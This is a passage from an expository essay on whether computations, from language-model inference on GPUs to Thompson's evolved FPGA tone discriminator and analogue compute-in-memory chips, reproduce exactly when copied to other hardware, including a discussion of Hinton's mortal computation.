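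Fixing the batch problem doesn't make two types of GPU produce the same output. One approach is to calculate more precisely. In one test by Yuan and colleagues, full FP32 cut the share of diverging texts from over 90% to 2.2%, but it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. They propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and expands them to 32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

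More precision makes disagreements rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The number of near-ties shrinks only in proportion to the gap, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changed tokens. Cooper and colleagues instead removed the cause with a program called ReproFuse. It adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the tables, and it replaces the tensor cores with simpler circuits that follow the arithmetic standard exactly. In seven test multiplications, ReproFuse gave the same bits on all three GPU types, while LayerCast never got all three to match. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

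In complete runs with ReproFuse, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set showed no divergence. In the twelfth, one text differed between chips because two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100 but very slightly different scores on the others. Cooper and colleagues traced this to the attention operation, which they had not rewritten. They tested only Nvidia chips, so it is still unknown whether the method gives identical bits on other manufacturers' chips.

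Getting bit-for-bit identical results can also help in reinforcement learning, where a language model produces answers, receives a score for each and adjusts its weights. Engineers often use one program to generate the answers and another to adjust the weights. Both programs hold the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answers. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's scores collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched bit for bit, and also when the engineers kept the mismatch but added a statistical correction for it.

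Most evolved robot controllers are far smaller than these models and much easier to keep identical. A program that adds the two-wheeled robot's eight sensor inputs in a fixed order, with standard rounding, will calculate the same motor speeds on any suitable chip. An engineer can also use whole numbers for the weights and sensor readings, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. If two copies did round differently, a difference in the seventh digit of a motor speed would rarely matter. It is more likely to matter in a controller that must choose between left and right, because a rounding difference could reverse the choice when the two options are nearly tied.

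### A seed fixes the draw but not the arithmetic

When a language model gives different answers to the same question, random sampling is often the cause. Fixing the seed removes that source of variation, but it doesn't ensure that the model computes the same probabilities each time.

In the two runs, "know" had probabilities of 49.75% and 46.64%. A program could choose the word by drawing a number between 0 and 1, picking "know" if the number is below its probability and otherwise moving on to "have". If the seed yields 0.48 in both runs, the first run would produce "know" and the second "have".

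Changing the seed can change the output of greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding makes no random draws. When Cooper and colleagues changed the seed on a single type of GPU, up to 25% of comparisons between texts showed a difference, because the new seed had changed which requests shared a batch. With ReproFuse, no comparisons showed a difference.

Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds to the variation in randomly sampled results, but their evidence for this is less clear than for greedy decoding. When they averaged 16 attempts at each of the 30 competition problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied more across set-ups in BF16 than in FP32, but with 64 attempts it varied more in FP32. They attribute the reversal to the small number of problems.

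### Chips that return wrong values

Manufacturing defects do sometimes change a chip's results. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported processor cores that had passed the manufacturer's tests but then occasionally calculated wrong answers, and called them "mercurial". A mercurial core usually gives no error message, so the wrong answer enters the next calculation. Engineers call this silent data corruption. The defect may affect only one component of the processor, in which case a small change to a program can make the errors appear or disappear. Such cores are extremely rare, but a company with a very large number of servers will encounter them regularly.

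Large models are trained on enough chips for silent corruption to matter. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's record of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Silent corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or one for roughly every 400 years of GPU time if all the GPUs ran throughout. That count leaves out any errors that nobody noticed. Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

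To find out what the errors do, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes that had failed the cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both nodes in a pair trained the same model with the same instructions, so any difference in their results had to come from the defect. Error rates for individual operations varied widely. The worst node got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of operation, several got fewer than one in a hundred million wrong, and three made no errors. The errors also came in bursts. In a longer test, one node matched its healthy partner for 450 training steps before their weights began to differ.

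During initial training, the models on the faulty nodes ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy nodes but almost the same error on the training data, so that error alone would not have revealed the fault. Most already-trained models that received further training on a faulty node also did well. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the healthy node's model scored 90.8%, and most of the faulty nodes' models scored within a point of that. They disagreed with the healthy node's model no more often than did a model trained on a healthy node with the examples in a different order. But one faulty node had a burst of errors near the end of training, and its model scored 56% before the extra training and zero after it.

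A defect like this is specific to one unit, as the argument from hardware requires, but it does not make that unit behave consistently. The errors come and go, so a mercurial chip may not even reproduce its own results. Once training is over, the altered weights are ordinary stored numbers, so an engineer can copy the model that scored zero to a healthy machine as exactly as any other model.

Two studies from 2026 look for protection that takes less computation than running everything twice. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied intermittent faults in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Their method repeats the latest training step when it detects a suspicious change to the weights. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately introduced faults at different points in the calculation.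 While the model was processing text, lasting damage came mainly from faults in the part of attention that calculates which earlier tokens are relevant. Recalculating that part, along with two other safeguards, kept training close to a fault-free run and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

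## Circuits evolved on one chip and moved to another

The argument from hardware fails for healthy digital chips because their circuits follow design rules that keep small differences between units from affecting how they behave. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, the most famous experiment in evolved electronics, broke those rules, so it is a much better test of the argument. The published results are less dramatic than the version people often retell, in which the circuit worked on one chip and no other, and later experiments give mixed evidence.

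### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip that a user can rewire by loading new bits into its memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, of which he used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could connect to its four neighbours and carry out a simple logical operation on the signals it received. Setting one cell's operation and connections took 18 bits, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. Loading these bits, which specified a circuit rather than the weights of a neural network, configured that corner of the chip as the circuit.

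The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people told him it couldn't be done. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

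He evolved a population of 50, starting from random strings, and tested every candidate on the real chip. Each test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The fitness was, apart from a small calibration,

fitness ∝ | average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |

Because only the size of the difference counted, either tone could produce the high output. Thompson had tried a cruder score that recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and those runs failed. Selection can favor a slightly better circuit only if that circuit gets a slightly better score.

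The best circuit passed unchanged into each new generation, and the other 49 were offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each. In the first generation, the best circuit output a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 2,800 the output was correct for both tones, apart from rapid glitches at 10 kHz, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

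### Outside the digital rules

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output usually ends up close to 0 or 5 volts. The output takes a few nanoseconds to pass through the voltages in between. In a conventional digital chip, the clock gives gates time to settle, which matters most in feedback loops, where a gate's output eventually returns to its own input.

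Without a clock, signals can run round a loop continuously, and small differences in speed accumulate. Suppose a loop has five gates, which take 4.0 nanoseconds each on one unit and 4.2 on another. A signal goes round in 20 nanoseconds on the first and 21 on the second. After ten trips, the signal on the second unit is 10 nanoseconds behind, about half a trip. If the output depends on where the signal is at a given moment, the two units can give different outputs from the same bits.

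Thompson allowed loops of any kind, and the final circuit was full of feedback. The fitness score depended only on the output, so a candidate that relied on speeds and in-between voltages could score as well as one that followed digital design rules. Partway through the run, the output took on waveforms that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

To find out which cells contributed to the circuit's performance, he wrote a program that picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the circuit did just as well, the cell stayed frozen. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so he also watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes. He counted 32 cells in the working circuit.

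Thompson found that freezing certain cells impaired the circuit even though no path of wires led from them to the output. Freezing one of those in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as a few unwanted pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Freezing one at the bottom right impaired the circuit severely. That cell's own result wasn't used, but two connections between other cells passed through it. Thompson suggested that the disconnected cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

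He and his colleague Paul Layzell later found that all the puzzling cells lay on or beside the routes of a few signals whose timing was critical. When they varied the delays of those signals in a simulation, the circuit misbehaved in much the same way as when they interfered with the cells. So the cells seem to have mattered because of where they were on the chip, regardless of the logical operation they were set to perform.

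They also found that whenever the input went high, the whole circuit became still within tens of nanoseconds and stayed still until the input fell again. A high pulse lasts about 0.5 milliseconds in the slow tone and 0.05 in the fast one. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the circuit had settled on the right output for its length, so something on the chip had registered how long the pulse lasted without any of the usual circuit activity. They guessed that charge slowly built up or drained away in some part of the chip that nobody had intended to store it, but they could not confirm this. They also simulated the circuit and built it out of separate small chips with similar delays, but neither version worked.

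This is good evidence for the first two premises of the argument from hardware. The circuit depended on a physical property of the chip, and the 1,800 bits contained no record of that property. But the third premise requires the property to differ enough between chips to matter, and a property can be missing from the genotype and still be the same on every chip of that model.

The same bits can give different behaviour even on one chip if its temperature changes. During evolution, the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone briefly jumped to 5 volts at times. The circuit could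 measure time only by the speed of its cells, which changes with temperature.

### Thompson's transfer tests

In his 1997 paper, Thompson asked whether the circuit would fail on another chip of the same model, since every chip has slightly different delays. He investigated this by loading the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previous best candidate lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of perfect fitness without further evolution. After another 100 generations of evolution in the new region, performance was perfect again. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the current best candidate got worse and another worked perfectly.

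Fitness was roughly proportional to the gap between the two average outputs, so a 7% loss would have shrunk the gap from 5 volts to about 4.65. For example, the output might have been at the wrong voltage for 3.5% of each tone. That would be a nuisance in a working device, but the circuit could still tell the tones apart.

Moving a circuit between two regions of one chip is an easier test than moving it to another chip, because the regions share a power supply and the same piece of silicon. Thompson and Layzell did try a different but nominally identical chip for their later analysis. They describe the circuit's performance there as "degraded" but give no figure. The word could cover anything from occasional glitches to frequent errors, but it probably doesn't mean the circuit stopped working altogether.

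Retellings tend to overstate this result. *On the Origin of Circuits* (sowbug, 2012) says that the chip used 37 of its 100 gates, that five of these were disconnected, and that the chip could no longer distinguish the tones when any one of the five was disabled. The correct number of cells is 32 (the 37 may come from adding the five to it), and disabling most of the disconnected cells did only slight harm. The article also says the circuit did not work "reliably" on other chips, which is fair. *On Evolvable Hardware*, a survey by Gordon and Bentley, goes further and says the design was not portable even to another area of the same chip. That is too strong for a loss of 7%, particularly since another candidate in the same population worked almost perfectly when moved.

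### Repeating the experiment on modern chips

Xilinx stopped making Thompson's chip soon afterwards. Manufacturers also began keeping the meaning of their configuration bits secret, which made this kind of evolution nearly impossible for two decades. It became practical again after engineers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) tested transfer more directly on this chip in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. (Derek Whitley is not the Whitley who trained the pole-balancing network.) They first designed an oscillator by hand, a chain of 96 blocks in which each block's output fed the next, and loaded it into four chips of the same model in the same room. The chips ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz. The fastest was about 6% faster than the slowest, and the two closest differed by 0.4%. The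 design was not evolved, so the variation came entirely from the chips.

Next they evolved an oscillator on one chip, with a population of 50 and no clock, for 100 generations. A separate device counted the output pulses for one second, and the fitness was

fitness = 1 / | target frequency − measured frequency |

A circuit that missed the target by 100 pulses a second scored 0.01, and one that missed by 4 scored 0.25. The best circuit hit the target in its test, but its pulses came irregularly, and its frequency later varied by as much as 100 Hz in either direction.

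When Whitley and colleagues loaded this circuit into three other chips, two gave no measurable output. The third produced a stronger signal at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. On the original chip, the circuit was also very sensitive to temperature. At 62°C the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After being chilled to 7°C, the circuit needed several minutes to warm up before it oscillated as usual.

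This is the best support for the popular claim in the literature on evolved circuits. All three chips received the same bits as the original, and two of them did nothing. Differences between chips that shifted a hand-made oscillator by a few per cent were apparently enough to stop an evolved one. However, this was a single evolved circuit, and it was unstable even on its original chip. The search also did not select for stability or for working on other chips. It tested circuits on one chip and counted their pulses for one second, so a steady oscillator and an erratic one got the same score if both produced the right number of pulses.

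*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's task, evolving a tone discriminator on an iCE40. Its abstract does not mention testing the circuit on a second chip. The replication shows that a new search on quite different hardware can find a circuit that does the same job. Its equipment could load new configurations more than 130 times as fast as earlier set-ups.

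A group at Heidelberg University had already evolved tone discriminators on a chip of its own design, a grid of 256 adjustable transistors. In *On the Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using Building Blocks*, Langeheine, Trefzer and colleagues report loading a random configuration into the chip before each test, so that a candidate couldn't benefit from charge left by the previous one. This precaution fits well with Thompson and Layzell's guess about stored charge. They also retested the best circuit of each run 100 times. The best of these clearly separated tones of 40 and 200 kHz, though less cleanly than Thompson's did. But in their worst retest, some of the others scored lower than a circuit that ignores its input and puts out a constant 2.5 volts. They must have scored higher during evolution. An analogue circuit can therefore fail to repeat its earlier behaviour even on the chip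 where it evolved, and someone who tested it only once on a second chip could easily mistake that failure for an effect of the move.

### Evolved circuits that survived the move

Analogue circuits evolved at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory remained stable when moved to other chips from the same fabrication lot. In *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*, Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues describe a chip with eight transistors joined by 24 switches, each set by one bit of a 24-bit genotype. They evolved circuits whose output current rises and then falls in a bell curve as the input voltage increases, finding solutions within 20 to 30 generations. They noticed no significant differences between chips running the same circuit.

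The Heidelberg group got a similar result with larger circuits. In *Intrinsic Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using a CMOS FPTA Chip*, Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel (2003) ran 100 searches for each of six types of logic gate, using a 5 by 5 block of their transistor grid. They then tested the evolved circuits on a second chip. The vast majority had similar errors on both chips, as did most of their evolved bell-curve circuits. The researchers concluded that the circuits did not rely on details of the particular transistors they had evolved on.

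These circuits most likely transferred when the oscillator did not because their tasks depend little on timing. A bell-curve circuit or a logic gate has to settle at the right voltage for a given input, and it doesn't much matter whether that takes 10 nanoseconds or 11. An oscillator or an unclocked tone discriminator has to produce or measure an interval of time using only the delays of its own components, and those delays vary between units, as the four hand-made oscillators showed. Langeheine and colleagues kept timing out of their task by shuffling the order of the test voltages. If the order is always the same, a circuit can score well by following the timing of the test, and they found that shuffling was both necessary and sufficient to prevent this.

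The size of the search space may also have mattered. Twenty-four switches allow about 17 million circuits, compared with 2¹⁸⁰⁰ for Thompson's string, a number with 542 digits. Many of the circuits that Stoica and colleagues found in simulation were only two to four switches away from a standard human design, and such a small chip leaves less room for strange solutions. But size can't be the whole explanation, because circuits evolved for the Heidelberg chip also transferred, and that chip needs 24 bits for each transistor cell, or 600 bits for a 5 by 5 block.

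The Jet Propulsion Laboratory also used four chips at once to save time. The software tested the 1,000 candidates in each generation four at a time, one on each chip. A successful design and its descendants would probably have landed on different chips in different generations, so a design that suited only one chip would have tended to be eliminated. This may have helped the designs transfer between chips, although nobody planned it as a safeguard. The chips' shared origin probably helped too, since units from one lot can be more alike than units from different lots. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

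The evolved circuits moved successfully between chips even though they did not stick to textbook behaviour. An open switch on the laboratory's chip still leaks a little current, and the circuits made use of the leak. Stoica and colleagues found that, apart from the human design, the solutions they tested from simulation failed on the real chip, and the solutions from the chip failed in simulation. The circuits depended on physical details that the simulator's model got wrong. They could still be copied because every unit has leaky switches, and dependence on physics makes a circuit hard to copy only if the physics varies from unit to unit.

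An engineer can also impose the digital rules on the search from the start. Gordon and Bentley describe early work at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory on a chip that wore out after about 10,000 reconfigurations, too few for a long evolutionary run. The researchers instead tested candidates in a logic simulator and banned feedback loops. Without loops, no circuit could depend on the exact speed of its gates, so a finished design would give the same results on any working chip of that type once its signals had settled. The genetic algorithm still involved randomness, but the ban on feedback made its designs portable.

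### Scoring each candidate on several chips

Thompson wanted to keep the search unrestricted because he thought this produced smaller and more efficient circuits. At the end of the 1997 paper, he proposed changing the fitness test instead. He planned to use about ten chips of the same model, chosen from separate batches so that they would differ as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and the supply voltage would vary. Each candidate would run on every chip, and its score would depend on how well it coped with all the conditions. The chips could work in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

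A small example shows how this changes what the algorithm selects. Suppose three candidates have these scores on three chips:

| Candidate | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Q | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| R | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

If the algorithm tests only on chip 1, it ranks P and Q equally and R last. If it uses the average, Q comes first and R is close behind. If it uses the worst score, R comes first by a wide margin. P does well only with the single-chip test, and repeated selection on either of the other scores would remove circuits like it from the population. An engineer who plans to load the same bits into thousands of units would probably prefer the worst score, because a circuit with a high average can still fail on one of them.

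Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried to evolve circuits that would work on different chips and under different conditions. According to Gordon and Bentley, he listed conditions that affected the original circuit: temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He then let the final population of the first experiment continue to evolve on five chips kept at the extremes of those conditions, in an apparatus he called the Evolvatron. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. Gordon and Bentley don't say how large the improvement was, and they add that a circuit that works at the extremes isn't guaranteed to work everywhere in between.

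Thompson and Layzell returned to the problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Silva and Floriano's presentation, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, summarises the aim as a circuit that could tell 1 kHz from 10 kHz, as before, but would also be robust.

Stoica's group used "mixtrinsic" evolution to close a different gap, the one between simulation and hardware. The software tests some members of each generation in a simulator and the rest on a real chip. A design that works only in the simulator may score well in one generation, but its descendants will eventually be tested on the chip and fail, so the designs that last are those that work in both. Gordon and Bentley note that the group also suggested using the method in the opposite way, rewarding circuits that behave differently on the chip and in the simulator, to find effects that the simulator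 leaves out.

Adding variety to the tests doesn't always work. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's results with Miller and Thomson's attempt to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers. That search tested each generation on a new random sample of the possible multiplications, and it failed to find a circuit that got all of them right. Evolution seemed to retain little from earlier samples. Thompson's method, by contrast, tests every candidate on all the chips in every generation, so a weakness on one of them always lowers the score.

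When multi-chip evolution succeeds, an engineer can once again copy the circuit simply by loading the same bits into each unit. Physical differences between the units then have little effect on the output, at least within the range of conditions tested. Voltage margins give digital designers the same benefit over a much wider range and with far more certainty.

### Keeping the whole population

If Thompson had saved only the winner, he would have seen its performance fall in the new region and missed the candidate that worked there almost perfectly.

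A population is useful here because it holds many variants that are about equally good in the original location. A mutation may make no difference there and still matter somewhere else, for example by sending a signal along a slightly faster route. Selection on the first chip has no reason to remove such a variant, and on the second chip it may be exactly what is needed. Suppose each of 50 candidates had a 5% chance of working well in a new location, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would work is

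1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The real chance would be lower than this calculation suggests, because members of a population are related and tend to fail together. Thompson says his population had become genetically very similar before its fitness began to rise. It still contained a candidate that suited the new region.

Layzell studied a related effect in circuits that develop faults. Gordon and Bentley report that when a fault disabled the best circuit in a population, another could often still do the task. Layzell called this populational fault tolerance and attributed it to the population's history. An earlier best circuit with a different design had left descendants, and parts of that design survived in genes that the current circuits no longer used.

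Individual circuits can also have some tolerance of their own. Evolution favours genotypes whose close variants also work, because a good genotype's line tends to die out if most of its mutations produce bad circuits. Gordon and Bentley describe how Thompson applied this to an evolved robot controller whose behaviour was stored as a table in memory. A stuck memory bit has the same effect as a mutation of that bit, and the controller was quite robust to such faults. Thompson had no equally good controller from another method to compare it with, so the role of evolution remained unproven. The principle is limited, because a new chip changes many delays slightly and at once, which no single mutation does.

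Moving a population still takes much less time than starting again. Each of Thompson's tests took about five seconds, so trying all 50 candidates in a new place would take about four minutes. The 100 generations that restored perfect performance would take about seven hours, against two to three weeks for the original run. With either procedure, the engineer ends up with a circuit that does the same job in the new location but has a different string of bits, so it is not a parameter copy.

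Manufacturers sometimes need to tune each chip individually. A group led by Tetsuya Higuchi used a genetic algorithm to tune filters for mobile phones, whose analogue components vary slightly from chip to chip. As Langeheine and colleagues explain, the algorithm adjusted 39 currents on each chip to compensate for its particular deviations. The settings therefore differ between chips so that the finished filters behave alike. Copying the settings from one chip to another would give the second chip corrections for deviations it doesn't have.

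## Manufacturing variation in analogue AI hardware

Analogue AI chips have the same problem as the phone filters, but with up to millions of settings instead of 39. Engineers design these chips to run neural networks on very little power by giving up part of the digital abstraction. Anyone can copy the digital weight file exactly, but each chip holds the weights as physical quantities that vary slightly from unit to unit. Whether two chips loaded with the same file behave alike depends on how large those differences are, how close the controller's decisions are, and how the engineer has prepared the weights or the chip.

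### Multiplying with a conductance

A digital chip usually keeps its weights in memory and moves them to a processor to use them. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) write in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that moving them can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. The analogue alternative is compute-in-memory, where the memory cells that store the weights also do the multiplying.

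Each cell has a conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance multiplied by the voltage across it. If the conductance represents a weight and the voltage represents an input, the current is their product. The cells form a grid in which each row carries one input voltage and each column is a wire that collects the currents from its cells:

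I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

A column of 1,000 cells therefore does 1,000 multiplications and adds up the results in one step.

A conductance can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight as the conductance of one cell minus that of a second. The toy controller evolved earlier had weights of 0.2 for the left wall sensor and −0.8 for the right one, plus a constant of 0.05, which a digital circuit can add at the end. Suppose 10 microsiemens of conductance represents a weight of 1, and 0.1 volts represents a sensor reading of 1. For the left sensor's weight, the first cell is then set to 2 microsiemens and the second to zero. For the right sensor's weight, the first is set to zero and the second to 8. A wall on the left produces a current of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 microamps. A wall on the right produces −0.8 microamps after the circuit subtracts the second cell's current.

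Converters at the edges of the grid turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents back into numbers. Karfakis and Gupta cite studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100, for models small enough to fit on the chip. The converters can use up much of this projected saving. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analogue calculation.

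The grids are also still small. According to *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest programmable grids hold about a million weights each, and a whole chip holds fewer than 100 million. That is enough for the four-million-weight Atari controllers of Such and colleagues but far too few for a large language model.

### Errors that last and errors that pass

Suppose an engineer wants a cell at exactly 2 microsiemens. Several things can go wrong, and they differ in how long the error lasts.

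| Error | What happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Device mismatch | Two cells of the same design respond differently to the same setting | As long as the unit |
| Programming error | Writing the weight leaves the conductance at 2.1, say, instead of 2 | Until the next write |
| Drift | The conductance changes over hours or days | Until someone corrects it or rewrites the weight |
| Read noise | The current fluctuates a little each time the chip uses the weight | One reading |

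Mismatch and programming error cause persistent differences between two units. Reloading the same file can also change a chip, because each load leaves a new set of small programming errors. Drift affects two units differently if their cells drift at different rates or if one was programmed earlier. Read noise occurs on every unit but doesn't cause lasting differences between them.

The output converter adds a different kind of error by rounding. A 6-bit converter can distinguish only 64 levels, and it clips any current outside its range. This error comes mostly from the design, like the rounding on a particular type of GPU, so it can make a whole product line less accurate without making one unit's output differ from another's.

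Researchers who simulate mismatch often give each device random errors that then stay fixed. *A High Throughput Generative Vector Autoregression Model for Stochastic Synapses* (2022) assigns each simulated memory cell its own random scaling factors when the simulation starts. A simpler version has one factor per weight:

y = Σ wᵢ (1 + dᵢ) xᵢ

Here y is the output, xᵢ is an input and wᵢ is the weight in the file. The mismatch dᵢ varies randomly from chip to chip but stays constant within each chip. If dᵢ is 0.05, the chip behaves as if wᵢ were 5% larger.

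### A 5% error and a flipped decision

An example controller has 100 weights, 50 of them +1 and 50 of them −1. When every input is 1, the weights' contributions cancel. A digital circuit then adds a constant of 0.4, so the exact output is 0.4. As before, a positive output means a right turn, so the controller turns right with a margin of 0.4.

If the mismatches are independent, with a standard deviation of 5%, each weight contributes an error with a variance of 0.05², or 0.0025. The variances of independent errors add, so the output has an error variance of 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The robot turns left if the error is below −0.4, which is 0.8 standard deviations below zero. If the error follows a normal distribution, that happens on about 21% of units.

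| Margin | Units that turn the wrong way | Pairs of units that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 49% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

A unit that turns left on this input will do so every time. If the 5% error were read noise instead, every unit would turn left on about 21% of attempts, and the engineer could fix the problem by averaging repeated readings. The average of 25 readings would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robot would turn the wrong way about once in 30,000 decisions. Averaging doesn't help with mismatch because each reading contains the same error.

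The table also shows why two analogue chips can look identical in a casual test. If 90% of a controller's inputs have a margin of at least 2 and the other 10% have a margin of 0.4, two units will agree on about 97% of inputs on average. They will disagree only on close decisions, as with near-ties in language models, but the same two units will disagree on the same inputs each time.

Some designs tolerate much less than 5% variation. *Computing with injection-locked spintronic diodes* (2022) simulated a network that multiplies using small magnetic devices whose output voltage is a parabolic function of the input current. Randomly varying the parabolas' parameters by ±2.5% reduced accuracy so much that the researchers judged the network unusable. A component's mismatch figure is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the circuit uses that component.

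### Hinton's argument for mortal computation

Hinton's idea of mortal computation is that learning machines could make use of this variation instead of suppressing it. He put the idea forward in a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, which Kleiner quotes. The abstract of a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), gives the argument in a compact form:

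1. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on different units, but this takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing.
2. Analogue hardware could do the calculations on much less power by exploiting the physical properties of each unit.
3. Those properties vary from unit to unit, and nobody has a good model of them.
4. So each unit has to learn its own weights, using a learning method that doesn't need such a model.
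5. Weights learned this way are useful only on that unit, and the knowledge is lost when the unit fails.

(A younger machine could still learn to imitate an older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".)

The first premise is mostly right. The second is plausible, but the energy projections above are for chips that run a finished model, so at least some of the energy saving doesn't require learning on each unit. The third is true of cheap analogue parts, although the claim that "nobody has a good model" is based on what engineers have measured so far and could stop being true.

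The inference to step 4 is the weak point. Learning on each unit is necessary only if no single set of weights can tolerate the variation and nobody can easily correct for it. Step 5 needs evidence beyond step 4, because weights that suit one unit best might still work fairly well on another.

Ulmann and colleagues accept that, with analogue memory grids, engineers can't simply train a network once and copy its weights from one unit to another. They say the network needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the system that will run it. Karfakis and Gupta claim in the same year that finished models can run accurately on such grids without retraining. But they agree that an unprepared model does badly, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

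Hinton notes that backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to change each weight in a digital network, scales much better than any known learning method for analogue hardware. He concludes that large digital systems are probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological ones, and he doesn't predict that mortal machines will prevail over them.

### Training weights to tolerate errors

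Hardware-aware training simulates analogue errors while the network learns. At each step, the program makes new random changes to the weights, calculates the output with the changed weights, and adjusts the original weights to reduce the error in that output. Like Thompson's plan to score each circuit on several chips, this keeps the network from depending on the faults of any one unit.

The model above shows what this training favours. If t is the correct output and σ is the standard deviation of the mismatch, the average squared mistake is

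(Σ wᵢxᵢ − t)² + σ² Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The first term is the network's ordinary error without mismatch. The second is the error added by mismatch, which falls when the network spreads a job across several weights. Suppose four sensors all read 1 whenever there is a wall. A network could put a weight of 1 on one of them or a weight of 0.25 on each. Both versions output 1 without mismatch, but with 5% mismatch the first has an error of 0.05 and the second 0.025. Ordinary training does not particularly favour the second version.

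Karfakis and Gupta cite Rasch and colleagues (2023) and Büchel and colleagues (2025), among others, for this approach. Its drawback is that it needs data and further training, which for the "analog foundation models" of Büchel and colleagues meant billions of tokens. Büchel and colleagues called for a method that would work on a finished model, after finding that the usual techniques for compressing digital models didn't make them robust enough.

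An engineer can also train a small correction and leave the main weights alone, which takes fewer resources. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) keeps the analogue weights fixed and adds small external modules, called adapters, that fit the model to the hardware and to a new task. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights holds a million numbers, while an adapter built from two thin tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, has only 16,000. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also adapts finished language models without retraining all their weights. An adapter trained against a general range of simulated errors can go into every unit, but one trained against the measured errors of a single chip is right only for that chip.

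Karfakis and Gupta's method requires no training. It uses the fact that a network can have different weights and still compute the same function. The choice between equivalent sets of weights hardly matters on a digital chip, but on an analogue chip it changes the size of the errors.

Their method first subtracts the average value of each input, so that the analogue grid handles only deviations from it. A digital circuit adds back the average's fixed contribution to the output, which the engineer has calculated in advance. The method then mixes the weights so that no single one is much larger than the rest, because the largest weight sets the scale for the whole grid. If the weights are 8, 1, 1 and 1, a cell at full conductance represents 8, and an error of 1% of the full range shifts any weight by 0.08.

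For four weights, a suitable mixing rule adds three of them, subtracts the fourth and halves the result, with a different weight subtracted each time:

(8 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 4.5

(8 + 1 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 4.5

(8 − 1 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 4.5

(−8 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 2 = −2.5

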